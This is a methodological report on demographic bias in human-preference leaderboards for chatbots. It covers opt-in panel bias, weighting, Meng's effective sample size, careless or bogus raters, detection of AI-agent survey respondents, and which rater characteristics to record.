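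Suppose people who have talked to an AI choose A over B 60% of the time, and other people choose A 40% of the time. If 64% of the raters but 29% of the population have talked to an AI, the evaluator reports 0.64 × 60 + 0.36 × 40 = 52.8%, and A appears to win. The true figure is 0.29 × 60 + 0.71 × 40 = 45.8%, so B should have won. The formula gives the same difference, 0.35 × 20 = 7 points.

Weighting by age helps only if it changes the weighted share of raters who have the trait. The 64% comes from a real sample whose age mix was already close to the census, so age weights could have lowered the figure by at most 3 points.

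The same formula applies within each weighting group, and the overall bias is the average of the groups' biases, weighted by population. Suppose the preference gap is 10 points at every age, but the trait is overrepresented by 20 points among people under 50 and by 50 points among older people. The bias is then 2 points in the younger group and 5 points in the older group. With 54% of adults under 50, the overall bias is 3.4 points.

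### The Prolific and Ipsos samples

The shares of 64% and 29% come from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of how Americans view AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples that were asked the same questions in November and December 2024. One had 1,099 US adults from Ipsos and several other survey panels, and the other had 1,510 from Prolific, which also recruited HUMAINE's participants. The researchers used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity.

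The samples were similar in age and sex but differed in other ways:

| Before weighting | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| None of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 48% | 16% |
| Work with AI | 19% | 31% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |

After census weighting, answers from the Ipsos and Prolific samples still differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. In the Ipsos sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% in the Prolific sample. Prolific participants also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk from it.

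Some of this could be due to unequal weighting. The researchers weighted the Ipsos sample by age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, but the Prolific sample only by age, sex and ethnicity. HUMAINE's weights also leave out education and income, so the comparison is still a reason for caution about weights of that kind. Kish's effective sample size would not have revealed the problem, because it was higher for Prolific (1,269) than for Ipsos (1,023).

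Pauketat and colleagues then estimated how much of the disagreement came from traits they had measured, including age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. They used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups into a part that their measured traits predict and a remainder. These traits explained only 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI and 8% of the gap in caution about artificial sentience.

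On the other four summary scores, the measured traits predicted a gap in the opposite direction to the one observed. For example, the Ipsos sample scored 5.0 points higher than the Prolific sample on how much of a mind people attribute to AI. But people with more exposure to AI tended to attribute more of a mind to it, and Prolific's participants had more exposure. Together, the measured traits predicted that the Prolific sample would score 2.2 points higher, so adjusting for them widens the gap to 7.2 points.

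In this survey, adding experience with AI to the weights would not have made the Prolific results match the Ipsos ones, even though the share of people with AI experience differed greatly between the samples. Most of the disagreement came from something the researchers had not measured, or from combinations of traits that their analysis did not capture.

The survey asked about attitudes to AI, not which of two answers people prefer. Two people can disagree about whether AI deserves moral concern and still prefer the same answer to a request for a recipe. The findings show that Prolific's participants can still differ from another sample after weighting, but not that HUMAINE ranked any model wrongly.

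The Ipsos figures can't be taken as the true values either. That sample matched the census on six characteristics, but its members also came from survey panels. They scored higher on all six summary scores, including moral concern and perceived threat, which could partly reflect a tendency to agree with any statement. But they also reported fewer experiences with AI, which that tendency would not produce. The 29% figure is also two years old, and more Americans have talked to an AI since then.

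### How much bias weighting removes

To measure a sample's error, researchers need questions with known answers. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) compared weighting methods using 24 benchmarks, mostly facts about people's lives that high-quality federal surveys had already measured. Before weighting, the opt-in samples missed these benchmarks by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The best weighting reduced the average error to about 6 points, which left roughly 70% of the original error.

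Weighting worked best when it used characteristics closely related to the question. On political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting. Demographic weights reduced it by 2.9 points, and adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity brought the total reduction to 11.7 points. The same additions made the results on personal finance slightly worse. Nobody has run an equivalent test for choices between chatbot answers, so it is hard to know which characteristics to record.

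As the sample grew from 2,000 to 8,000 people, the average margin of error fell from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

Part of the problem is how people join opt-in panels. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples with three panels recruited from randomly chosen home addresses, using a 2021 survey of 29,937 US adults and weighting all six samples in the same way. Across 28 benchmarks, the average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the randomly recruited panels. But all three randomly recruited panels overestimated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point.

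On the 25 benchmarks that Pew could check by group, the opt-in samples had an average error of 6.4 points for all adults, but 11.2 for people aged 18 to 29 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees Pew's survey methods, says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that opt-in polls can match randomly recruited ones when they measure the opinion of all adults, but have produced wrong results for young adults and for rare behaviors. An evaluator using an opt-in panel should therefore be more cautious about a ranking for young people than about the national one.

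### Large samples and small biases

The version of effective sample size that counts bias, which Kawano and colleagues use, comes from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Meng shows that the error in any unweighted sample average is the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that took part, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome (0.5 for an evenly split vote), and ρ (rho) is the correlation between taking part and the outcome across the whole population. The correlation is positive if people who prefer A are more likely to take part, and close to zero if the sample is random.

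Setting the squared error equal to that of a random sample gives:

effective sample size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election by comparing a large online survey with the official results. The estimated correlation for Donald Trump was about −0.005, meaning that his supporters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. Meng then imagined combining enough polls to reach 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. The effective sample size would be 1/99 × 1/0.005², or about 404. The usual formula would give a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point, but the actual error would be about 2.5 points.

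A version of the formula for weighted samples shows when weighting reduces the error. Weights can bring ρ closer to zero, but uneven weights increase the second term. In the earlier age example, where raters aged 55 and over had a weight of 3.8, the second term becomes 1.39 times as large, so the weights reduce the error only if they cut ρ by more than 28%.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the votes, because everyone who voted took part. An evaluator may find it easier to start from a possible bias, such as the 7 points in the worked example. For a close contest, Meng's result then becomes:

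effective sample size = 1 / (1/n + 4 × bias²)

Here n is the number of raters, or Kish's effective sample size if the evaluator has weighted them. Bias is expressed as a proportion, so a bias of 7 points is 0.07.

| Bias | 1,000 raters | 10,000 raters | 1 million raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 714 | 2,000 | 2,494 |
| 2 points | 385 | 588 | 625 |
| 5 points | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 7 points | 49 | 51 | 51 |

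With a 7-point bias, an estimate from a million raters is no more accurate than one from 51 people chosen at random. If Arena's voters favor one model in a pair by 2 points more than the public does, millions of votes on that pair give an estimate about as accurate as one from 625 people chosen at random.

### Careless raters and automated answers

A panel can also give misleading results because some people answer without reading, or lie about who they are. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024 and asked some questions whose true answer is almost certainly no. Of these respondents, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 6% claimed to use Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist, and 18% failed at least one of four such questions.

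Gallup found a similar difference between types of panel. Raynes and Marlar (2026), in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, checked answers for 21 warning signs, such as finishing too fast or choosing the same option repeatedly. Respondents from seven opt-in panels averaged 1.9 warning signs, compared with 0.7 in Gallup's randomly recruited panel. About 18% of the opt-in respondents had four or more, compared with 3% in Gallup's panel. The two surveys were not identical, so the comparison is approximate.

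Careless votes affect a ranking less than they affect an estimate of space travel. If the evaluator randomizes which answer appears on which side, careless raters will split about evenly between the models. A's win rate then moves toward 50%:

reported win rate = (1 − c) × true win rate + c × 50%

Here c is the share of careless raters. With c at 18%, a true win rate of 60% becomes 58.2%, and A still wins.

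The greater risk is to comparisons between groups. Suppose model A's true win rate is 60% among both younger and older people, but 30% of the younger raters and 5% of the older ones are careless and choose at random. The evaluator would report 57.0% and 59.5%, wrongly suggesting that the groups' tastes differ. In the middle of HUMAINE's July 2026 table, a 2.5-point difference moves a model five or six places.

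Mercer's results make it plausible that careless answers are more common among people who report belonging to certain groups. The trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than people who said they were White, and also flagged people who said they were 18 to 29 especially often. Mercer attributes this to insincere respondents who falsely claim to belong to these groups, not to carelessness among young or Hispanic people. Census weights can make the problem worse. In the AIMS survey, 8% of Prolific's sample was Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population, so each of these participants would need a weight of about 2.4. Anyone who had lied about being Hispanic would get the same weight.

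Some people lie about their country. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how a researcher named Litman found people buying and selling the account numbers of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English. An evaluator comparing countries needs to verify where raters are, because such accounts would blur the differences between countries.

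Removing bad respondents is harder than finding evidence of them. Mercer tested three methods and checked how many people answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, something almost no truthful person would do:

| Screening method | Respondents removed | Answered yes 10 or more times, among those left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% |
| CloudResearch's automated screening | 48% | 2% |
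| Matching names to a voter file | 64% | 12% |

Voter-file matching failed because it removed many honest people who didn't want to give their name and address. Trap questions and automated screening did about equally well, but automated screening discarded far more people. A panel may also run out of people in a small group if the evaluator removes nearly half of them.

AI agents that can complete a survey on their own are a newer problem. HUMAINE's checks for one-word messages and repeated pasting would probably miss them, because good agents write full, relevant answers. If the agents consistently favored one style of answer, their votes would bias the ranking instead of only adding noise.

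Estimates of how common these agents are vary widely. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Andrew Gordon, a co-author of the HUMAINE study, and colleagues tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk as automated, but no more than 1% from any other platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), between 6% and 41% of participants failed AI-detection tests, depending on the platform. The same tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of people tested in person.

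The two teams used different tests and may have tested different platforms. Some of the disagreement could also come from people who write their own answers with AI help. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often confuse these people with fully automated respondents. Gordon wrote the letter with four others, one of whom formerly advised Prolific.

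Prolific funded the study that found few agents, and it also built the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the tool correctly classified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones in a trial. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has built an AI agent that can pass as a survey respondent, objected that outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific hasn't released the tool. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the technology was changing too quickly to predict even a couple of months ahead, so a low rate in early 2026 is weak evidence that the rate will be low in a study starting now.

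Prolific's chief executive says the company now checks participants' identity documents and monitors studies for non-human behavior. In *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), the executive names inattentive people as the more immediate concern. Gordon and colleagues also found that the quality of human answers varied far more between types of platform than the presence of agents could explain. Panels that recruit and manage their own participants did best. Prolific runs such a panel, so it benefits from this finding too.

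### Checks an evaluator can run

The cheapest check is to ask raters a few benchmark questions, which are questions that a reliable survey has already asked in the target population, and to keep the survey's wording. The evaluator leaves these questions out of the weighting, then compares the raters' weighted answers with the survey's results. At least one question should be about AI, because experience with chatbots is more likely to affect preferences between them than, say, home ownership is.

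Suppose 85% of 1,000 raters say they use chatbots, while Pew's figure for US adults is 49%. If A's win rate is 54% among users and 50% among non-users, the bias from this trait is 0.36 × 4, or 1.4 points. But only 150 of the raters are non-users, so the 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 8.7 points, which gives the bias a margin of about 3.1. The evaluator would need to recruit more non-users to learn whether the bias matters.

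Matching a benchmark is only weak evidence that the votes are unbiased. Prolific's AIMS sample matched the census on age and sex but still gave different answers from the Ipsos sample. A wide miss is more informative because it identifies a trait that the evaluator can test with the formula or add to the weights.

A more direct check is to give the same task to a small sample of randomly recruited people. If 400 of them and 1,000 panel members compare the same two models, the difference between their win rates has a margin of error of about 5.8 points. A comparison of this size would detect a 7-point bias about two times in three, but a 2-point bias only about one time in ten. The random sample is therefore more useful on one or two important pairs than spread across every pair in the ranking. Some invitees will decline, so this sample can be biased too, though Pew's results suggest it would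 be less biased than the panel.

The evaluator can also combine the samples. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality samples far more weight than their size suggests. If a panel of 10,000 has a bias of about 5 points in an unknown direction, the most accurate average gives the 400 random raters about 80% of the weight.

Raynes and Marlar advise using cases flagged as careless to test how sensitive the results are before deciding whether to exclude them. For a ranking, this means fitting it with and without the flagged raters and reporting any models that change places. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) proposes recruiting widely for a short first study, then inviting only the people who gave good answers to take part in the main one. This should reduce noise, but the people who remain may be more educated or more patient than the population,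 so the evaluator should compare them with those who did not continue.

Finally, the evaluator can calculate a sensitivity range, which shows how far the result would move under different assumptions about a missing trait. The table starts from the reported win rate of 52.8% and gives A's true win rate for several combinations of these assumptions.

| Trait's excess share among raters | Preference gap of 4 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 20 points |
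|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 52.4% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 20 points | 52.0% | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| 35 points | 51.4% | 49.3% | 45.8% |

A loses in three of the nine cases. Dividing A's lead over an even split by the trait's excess share gives the preference gap at which the winner changes, here 2.8/0.35, or 8 points. If people with the trait might prefer B instead, the evaluator should add the same amounts as well as subtract them.

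Choosing realistic values is the hard part. An evaluator can get the excess share from benchmark questions and, if they recorded the trait, the preference gap from the raters' votes. For an unrecorded trait, Meng suggests borrowing values from similar studies. The only close candidates so far are attitude surveys and opinion polls, where errors of 5 to 10 points were common. Choices between two answers may be less closely tied to who joins a panel, so those figures are better as a cautious upper range than as an estimate.

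An evaluator comparing many models can refit the ranking under several assumptions about how much of the population has the trait, such as 30%, 50% and 70%, and list the models whose rank changes.

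## Choosing which demographic characteristics to record

An evaluator can weight raters only by characteristics somebody recorded. Petrova and colleagues weighted HUMAINE by age, ethnicity and politics, but not by gender, education or income. Other projects record different sets of characteristics, and most academic evaluations report very little about their raters.

### What five projects record

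HUMAINE and Arena are leaderboards, and so is SEAL Showdown, which the data company Scale AI launched in September 2025. PRISM and Community Alignment are public datasets of people's choices between model answers. Researchers use them to study and train models for people with different preferences.

| Project | Characteristics recorded | What outsiders can see | Adjustment for who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
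| HUMAINE | Age, ethnicity, politics, country; education in later data | Votes with raters' groups | Weights by age, ethnicity and politics |
| PRISM | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, country, English proficiency, chatbot use | Each person's choices | A US and UK subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
| Community Alignment | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, country | Each person's choices | Subsets in five countries balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
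| SEAL Showdown | Age, education, profession, country, language | Rankings by group, but no votes | None |
| Arena | None that it describes | Votes with the prompt's language and type of task | None |

Instead of weighting some people's choices more heavily, researchers can select a balanced subset, a group that already has the right demographic mix, and set aside everyone else's choices. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that PRISM's balanced subset contains 473 of its 1,500 people and Community Alignment's contains 2,215 of 3,603. Neither subset is balanced by education, although education partly determined how much Community Alignment's raters were paid. For a separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues used a polling company and did match education and region.

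Anyone with a project's data can analyze a characteristic that its ranking left out, but only if the project recorded it. Arena seems not to have recorded raters' ages, so no later analysis can recover them. HUMAINE could add gender without asking a new question, because Prolific already knows its members' sex and offers samples matched on it. SEAL Showdown analyzes votes by age, education and country but does not weight by them, so it can show how groups differ, but its overall ranking still reflects an unusual mix of people.

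None of the three leaderboards describes a ranking by gender, income, religion or disability.

### How often researchers report who the raters were

Academic evaluations are usually much smaller than these projects and report less. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers at the main computational linguistics venues. In each task, people labeled or wrote texts, or judged a model's output. The table shows how often the papers reported each characteristic.

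| Characteristic | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Politics | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The education figures come from a lenient count, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues treated education as reported whenever a paper called its raters experts. They also found that papers evaluating models gave less detail about their methods than papers creating datasets.

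Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read by hand 284 papers that used people to judge long answers or other long texts. Of these papers, 29% gave no demographic information about the raters. Gender was reported in 12%, apparently counting only the papers that gave some demographic information. That would be about 8.5% of all 284 papers, close to the figure in the larger review.

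Better reporting would not make most of these studies representative, because they have too few raters to weight to a census. Among papers that gave the number of raters, Mei and colleagues found a median of three. Readers can still use the raters' age and gender to judge whether the raters suited the task.

### SEAL Showdown's users and rankings

Scale knows much more about SEAL Showdown's raters than Arena appears to know about its voters. SEAL Showdown runs inside a chat application where Scale's contributors, freelancers who help produce AI training data, can use leading models for free. The application occasionally offers to compare the user's current model with another. The user can decline before seeing the answers, and the application names the models only after the vote. Scale then fits a Bradley–Terry model that adjusts for the answers' length, formatting and loading time.

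The users differ greatly from the general public. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that 58.2% of them are between 18 and 34 and only 7.4% are 55 or over. By region, 32.3% are in Asia, 25.0% in North America and 20.4% in Europe. Just 5.1% have no education beyond high school. The report lists 88.6% as having a college degree, but that includes people still studying, so the real share is probably lower.

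Weighting could correct this mix only by sharply reducing the effective sample size. In the United States, roughly 37% of adults have no education beyond high school. To match that figure, each such rater would need a weight of 37/5.1, or 7.3, and 1,000 raters would have an effective sample size of about 320. Recruiting more people without degrees would work much better.

Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, summarizes the first results by group:

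- **Age:** ChatGPT led among people aged 30 to 50 and tied with Claude among those aged 18 to 30. Gemini joined them in first place among people over 50.
- **Region:** ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude elsewhere. Gemini joined the tie in Africa and Oceania.
- **Language:** Gemini did better with people who did not use English than with those who did.

The post gives no scores, and the regional results may mostly reflect how many votes each region cast. Scale treats two models as tied when their margins of error overlap, so small groups produce more ties. In the overall ranking two days earlier, GPT-5 Chat scored 53 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their margins of error added up to about 16 points. Margins widen when there are fewer votes, so in any group with less than about 9% of the votes they would cover the 53-point gap and the models would tie, even if the group had the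 same preferences as everyone else.

Africa and Oceania have the smallest shares of users, at 8.6% and 2.1%. If votes are distributed like users, chance alone would produce Gemini's ties there. ChatGPT's clear lead in Europe is harder to explain this way, because Europe has fewer users than Asia or North America, where ChatGPT only tied.

The result for people over 50 is also more convincing. They probably make up about 14% of users, enough to tell the two models apart if the group's preferences matched the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with older raters in HUMAINE, which recruited different people by a different method.

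### Occupation

Scale has also published the largest analysis of a characteristic that HUMAINE leaves out, in this case profession. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, studied 108,176 prompts from Showdown comparisons. They took each user's latest job title from a résumé and used a language model to sort the titles into 12 professions. They then tested whether including profession makes a ranking model fit the votes better.

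The test statistic was 393, whereas chance would give about 209 on average. Adjusting for the topic of the prompt reduced the statistic to 305, which is still far above chance.

These figures show that profession has some effect, but with more than 100,000 votes even a small effect is detectable. For fairly even contests and independent votes, a rough conversion is:

typical shift in win rate = ½ × √((test statistic − 209) / number of comparisons)

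This gives about 2.1 percentage points, or 1.5 after allowing for topic. In the middle of HUMAINE's July 2026 table, a difference of 2 points corresponds to four or five places. The shift will be larger for some professions and models and smaller for others.

The effect may be stronger within a single kind of work. In 32,535 comparisons about coding, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models higher than other users did. The study's text does not include scores for this difference.

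Part of the effect probably comes from what people ask. Gu and colleagues found that more than half of the questions doctors and lawyers asked about their own fields were highly difficult. People outside medicine asked more about sleep, exercise and skin conditions. Controlling for topic only partly removes this influence, because a surgeon and a patient can both ask about an operation and need very different answers.

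Occupation is important for a company choosing a model for its engineers or lawyers. It is less useful for a ranking based on all adults' preferences, since many adults are retired, studying or not working for other reasons, and a former job may be a poor guide to what they want now.

### Gender, and empathy in answers to dilemmas

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, compares model rankings by gender, using 6,860 responses from men and 3,871 from women. DeepSeek Chat came first among men and DeepSeek Reasoner among women, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second in both groups. The leads were small. Among men, DeepSeek Chat led by 0.10 in latent skill, which on the standard logistic scale means winning about 52.5% of comparisons with Claude. Among women, DeepSeek Reasoner led by only 0.02.

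About 64% of those responses came from men, about 15 percentage points more than men's share of adults. Even if men's and women's rates of preferring one model over another differed by 10 points, this imbalance would bias the average by only 1.5 points. Gender is still worth including in the weights because nearly every panel records it and both sexes are easy to recruit.

*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) covers both demographics and personality. It reanalyzes more than 1,300 comparisons in which about 210 people judged advice on personal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when the person is already short of it. Participants reported their gender, age, country, education and use of AI, and completed an empathy questionnaire. The researchers ranked nine models within each group.

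Empathy appeared to make a large difference to how participants ranked the models. Llama 3 70B was in the top two among people with high empathy but fifth overall. Qwen1.5 110B was first or second among people with low empathy. Participants' comments fit this pattern. They described Llama 3 70B as emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations, compared with 58% for Qwen1.5 110B.

The samples are small, however. Splitting the participants in half leaves roughly 80 comparisons per model in each half, with a standard error of 5 to 6 percentage points. The country results are even less reliable, because only 26 participants were American. At about six comparisons each, they would have judged each model about 20 times, for a standard error of 11 points. Qwen1.5 110B's rank differed by up to seven places between the UK and the US, but chance could easily produce a gap that large.

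The researchers attribute the country gap partly to higher empathy among British participants, but their own table of scores shows higher empathy among the Americans.

Even if the empathy result holds up, an evaluator could not use a census to weight by empathy. The result would be more useful for explaining why people of the same age and education disagree, or for designing a chatbot that adapts to its user.

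### Education and experience with AI

Education strongly predicts who uses chatbots, but there is little published evidence on whether it changes which answers people prefer. SEAL Showdown records users' education, but neither Scale AI nor Gu reports which models lead at each education level. In the dilemma study, only 20 people had no education beyond high school. Prolific's June 2026 analysis of HUMAINE included education, but reported its effect together with those of age, country and ethnicity.

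Education probably has some effect on raters' preferences, because it affects the vocabulary they find comfortable, the tasks they bring to a chatbot and their ability to spot mistakes in an answer. A graduate might prefer a dense explanation that another reader would find tiring. An evaluator could test this easily by asking raters for their highest qualification and adding it to the ranking model.

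People's experience with AI is also closely related to whether they take part in a study, as the gap between the Prolific and Ipsos samples in the AIMS survey showed. SEAL Showdown provides little evidence about beginners, because its raters work on AI training data and choose to use the chat application. The dilemma study included only 24 people who never used AI.

Chen and colleagues' results for Arena voters suggest that practice changes people's standards more than their choice of winner. But these voters already used chatbots when they began voting, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a first-time user would prefer.

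### Language, income, religion, disability and place

Language is the best supported of these characteristics. Gemini did better with people who did not use English, and Moondra and colleagues found that Arena votes agree more when grouped by language. Both findings concern the language of the conversation, which can differ from a person's first language. English accounts for 64.8% of SEAL Showdown's language total, although only 27.1% of users live in North America or Oceania. Many of the English users elsewhere are probably writing in a second language, and they may want simpler wording than native speakers. An evaluator should record both the language of the conversation and the person's first language.

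For income, religion, disability and place of residence within a country, neither HUMAINE nor SEAL Showdown reports how models rank, and the dilemma study did not record them. Their absence from the results says nothing about how much they matter. What is known about each suggests different priorities:

- **Income:** Chatbot use among US adults rises with income, so income is probably linked to who takes part. Its effect on preference is open.
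- **Religion:** Prolific's AIMS sample had more people without a religion than the comparison sample. Zhang and colleagues also found wide differences within countries over traditional and secular answers, so religion could well affect choices about advice or grief.
- **Disability:** A blind person using a screen reader may dislike the tables and headings that other raters reward. An ordinary sample would contain too few blind people to detect this.
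- **Place of residence:** Rural and urban users may ask about different services, and a model may know less about small towns. Differences of this kind are more likely to show up in local questions than in requests for a recipe.

### Why a weak predictor can still change the average

Research on annotators, the people who label texts for AI projects, gives some reason to doubt that recording more characteristics will help. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) built models to predict how individual annotators would label toxic content. Adding components for annotators' demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that an individual behaves like the average member of their group.

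*Who and What?* (2026) also attributes much of the disagreement between annotators to individuals reacting differently to particular texts, rather than to the annotators' characteristics alone. Similarly, demographics explained only about 1% of the variation in raters' judgments of chatbot answers in HUMAINE.

These findings are a strong argument against guessing a person's preferences from their age or ethnicity, but a much weaker one against weighting, because estimating a population average does not require predicting any individual's preferences.

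Suppose model A wins 53.7% of comparisons among people with some college education and 43.7% among everyone else. If 37% of the population has no college education, A's true win rate is 50.0%. Education explains less than 1% of the variation in votes, and knowing a person's education would raise the accuracy of guessing their vote only from 50% to about 55%.

In a sample with SEAL Showdown's mix, only 5.1% of raters are in the second group, so A's win rate becomes 0.949 × 53.7 + 0.051 × 43.7 = 53.2%. The error of 3.2 points, which the bias formula also gives, would move a model about seven places in the middle of HUMAINE's table. Individual quirks largely cancel out across thousands of raters, but underrepresenting the second group skews the result in the same direction however many people vote.

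### The cost of adding more axes

HUMAINE's American categories for age, ethnicity and politics form 36 cells. Adding two genders and four levels of education multiplies the number of cells by eight, to 288. The table assumes a study with 12,000 American comparisons, 28 models and cells of equal size.

| | 36 cells | 288 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per cell | 333 | 42 |
| Appearances per model in each cell | 24 | 3 |
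| Rater pay for 100 comparisons per cell | £8,100 | £64,800 |

The last row uses HUMAINE's rate of about £2.25 per comparison, but money alone would not fill the smallest cells. Suppose 6% of adults are Asian, and within this group 30% are 55 or over, half are women, a third are Republicans and a quarter have no education beyond high school. If these traits were independent, only about 75 people in a panel of 100,000 would have all five. Most would be unavailable on any given day, and an opt-in panel probably has fewer than 75.

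Evaluators can avoid most of this burden by not crossing every axis with every other. Raking needs only the total for each group, and HUMAINE's ranking model adds up a separate adjustment for each axis. With either method, the two extra axes raise the number of groups from 10 to 16, whereas crossing every axis raises the number of cells from 36 to 288. An evaluator who suspects that two characteristics interact, such as age and education, can add just that combination.

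Each new axis still makes the weights more uneven. Suppose that weighting by any one axis multiplies the variance by 1.2 and that the weights for different axes are unrelated. Three axes multiply it by 1.2³, or 1.73, which leaves an effective sample size of 58% of the raters. Five axes leave 40%. The added variance is worth accepting when an axis removes a real bias, but an axis unrelated to preference adds noise without reducing bias.

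More axes also create more false alarms. Comparing 28 models between two groups on each of nine axes takes 252 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 13 apparent differences. The evaluator should name the main comparisons before seeing the votes and treat any others as ideas to test with new raters.

### Privacy and categories that do not fit

Recording more about raters makes them easier to identify. A combination of age, ethnicity, political party and education may describe only a handful of people in a panel, and their conversations can contain the details needed to tell them apart. Conversations can also reveal information about raters' health, which was the most common subject in HUMAINE. UK and EU data protection law gives extra protection to information about ethnicity, religion, political opinions and health, so an evaluator generally needs explicit consent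 or another specific legal basis to collect it.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues support fuller reporting but warn that it should not push researchers into collecting sensitive information they don't need. Evaluators can check whether they need a characteristic by trying to name the weight or comparison they will use it for. Raters should be able to skip a demographic question and still take part.

Scale AI analyzes only groups with at least 100 users and does not release the votes behind its ranking. This protects users but prevents outsiders from reweighting or checking the results. A compromise is to publish votes with broad groups, such as ten-year age bands, and keep the conversations private. Publishing each rater's exact weight can undo this protection, because an unusual weight may reveal a rare combination of characteristics, but rounding the weights reduces the risk.

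Standard categories can also hide the differences an evaluator is looking for. In a 2023 study of online attacks in Singapore, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues reproduce as an example of thorough reporting, 14 annotators described their ethnicity in their own words. Their answers included Chinese, Malay, Gorontalo, Minang, Javanese, "Asian" and mixed. HUMAINE's American categories would put nearly all the annotators in one group.

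Free-text questions let people describe themselves in their own words, but the answers are hard to match to census figures, which use fixed categories. The evaluator can ask both kinds of question, using the census wording for weighting and the free-text answers for analysis. With few raters, the free-text answers are more useful for understanding individual votes than for ranking models.

Small groups need similar care. *Creativity Benchmark* has only 128 responses from non-binary people, and its estimates for them run from about +0.85 for Grok 3 Beta to −0.85 for Mistral Large, a spread of about 1.7 compared with 0.47 among men. *Creativity Benchmark* attributes the extreme figures to noise. It would be a mistake to delete these people's votes or to report that non-binary people strongly prefer Grok. The evaluator can keep their votes in the overall ranking, use partial pooling to estimate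 the group's own results, and report those results with a margin of error.

Education categories vary too. Scale's "professional" level covers people who finished a university program and work in a professional field, which combines a qualification with a job. No census counts people that way. An evaluator planning to weight by education should copy the wording and answer options of the survey that supplies the population figures.

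### A rule for choosing axes

The right axes depend on whether the evaluator wants an accurate average or wants to know whether any group is badly served.

If the goal is an accurate average, a characteristic is worth adding when it is linked to both participation and preference, after accounting for the characteristics already in use. Reliable population figures must also exist for it. For instance, if raters' use of AI already accounts for the effect of income, adding income will make the weights more uneven without reducing the bias. When the link to preference is unknown, the evaluator can record the characteristic in a pilot, estimate the preference gap between groups, and multiply it by the overrepresented group's excess share of the sample to estimate the bias.

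The table applies this rule to a ranking meant to describe all US adults.

| Characteristic | Linked to taking part? | Linked to preference? | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Yes | Plausible, but little published evidence | Record and weight |
| Experience with AI | Yes, strongly | Uncertain, especially for beginners | Record, and test weights from a reference survey |
| Gender | Depends on the panel | Small differences in one study | Record and weight, as it costs little |
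| Occupation | Probably | Yes, by about 2 points | Report separately for workplace tools |
| First language | Probably | Likely | Record, and recruit more non-native speakers |
| Income | Probably | Unknown | Pilot before adding it to the weights |
| Religion | Probably | Plausible for personal advice | Pilot with consent |
| Disability | Unknown | Plausible for some formats | Recruit a separate sample |

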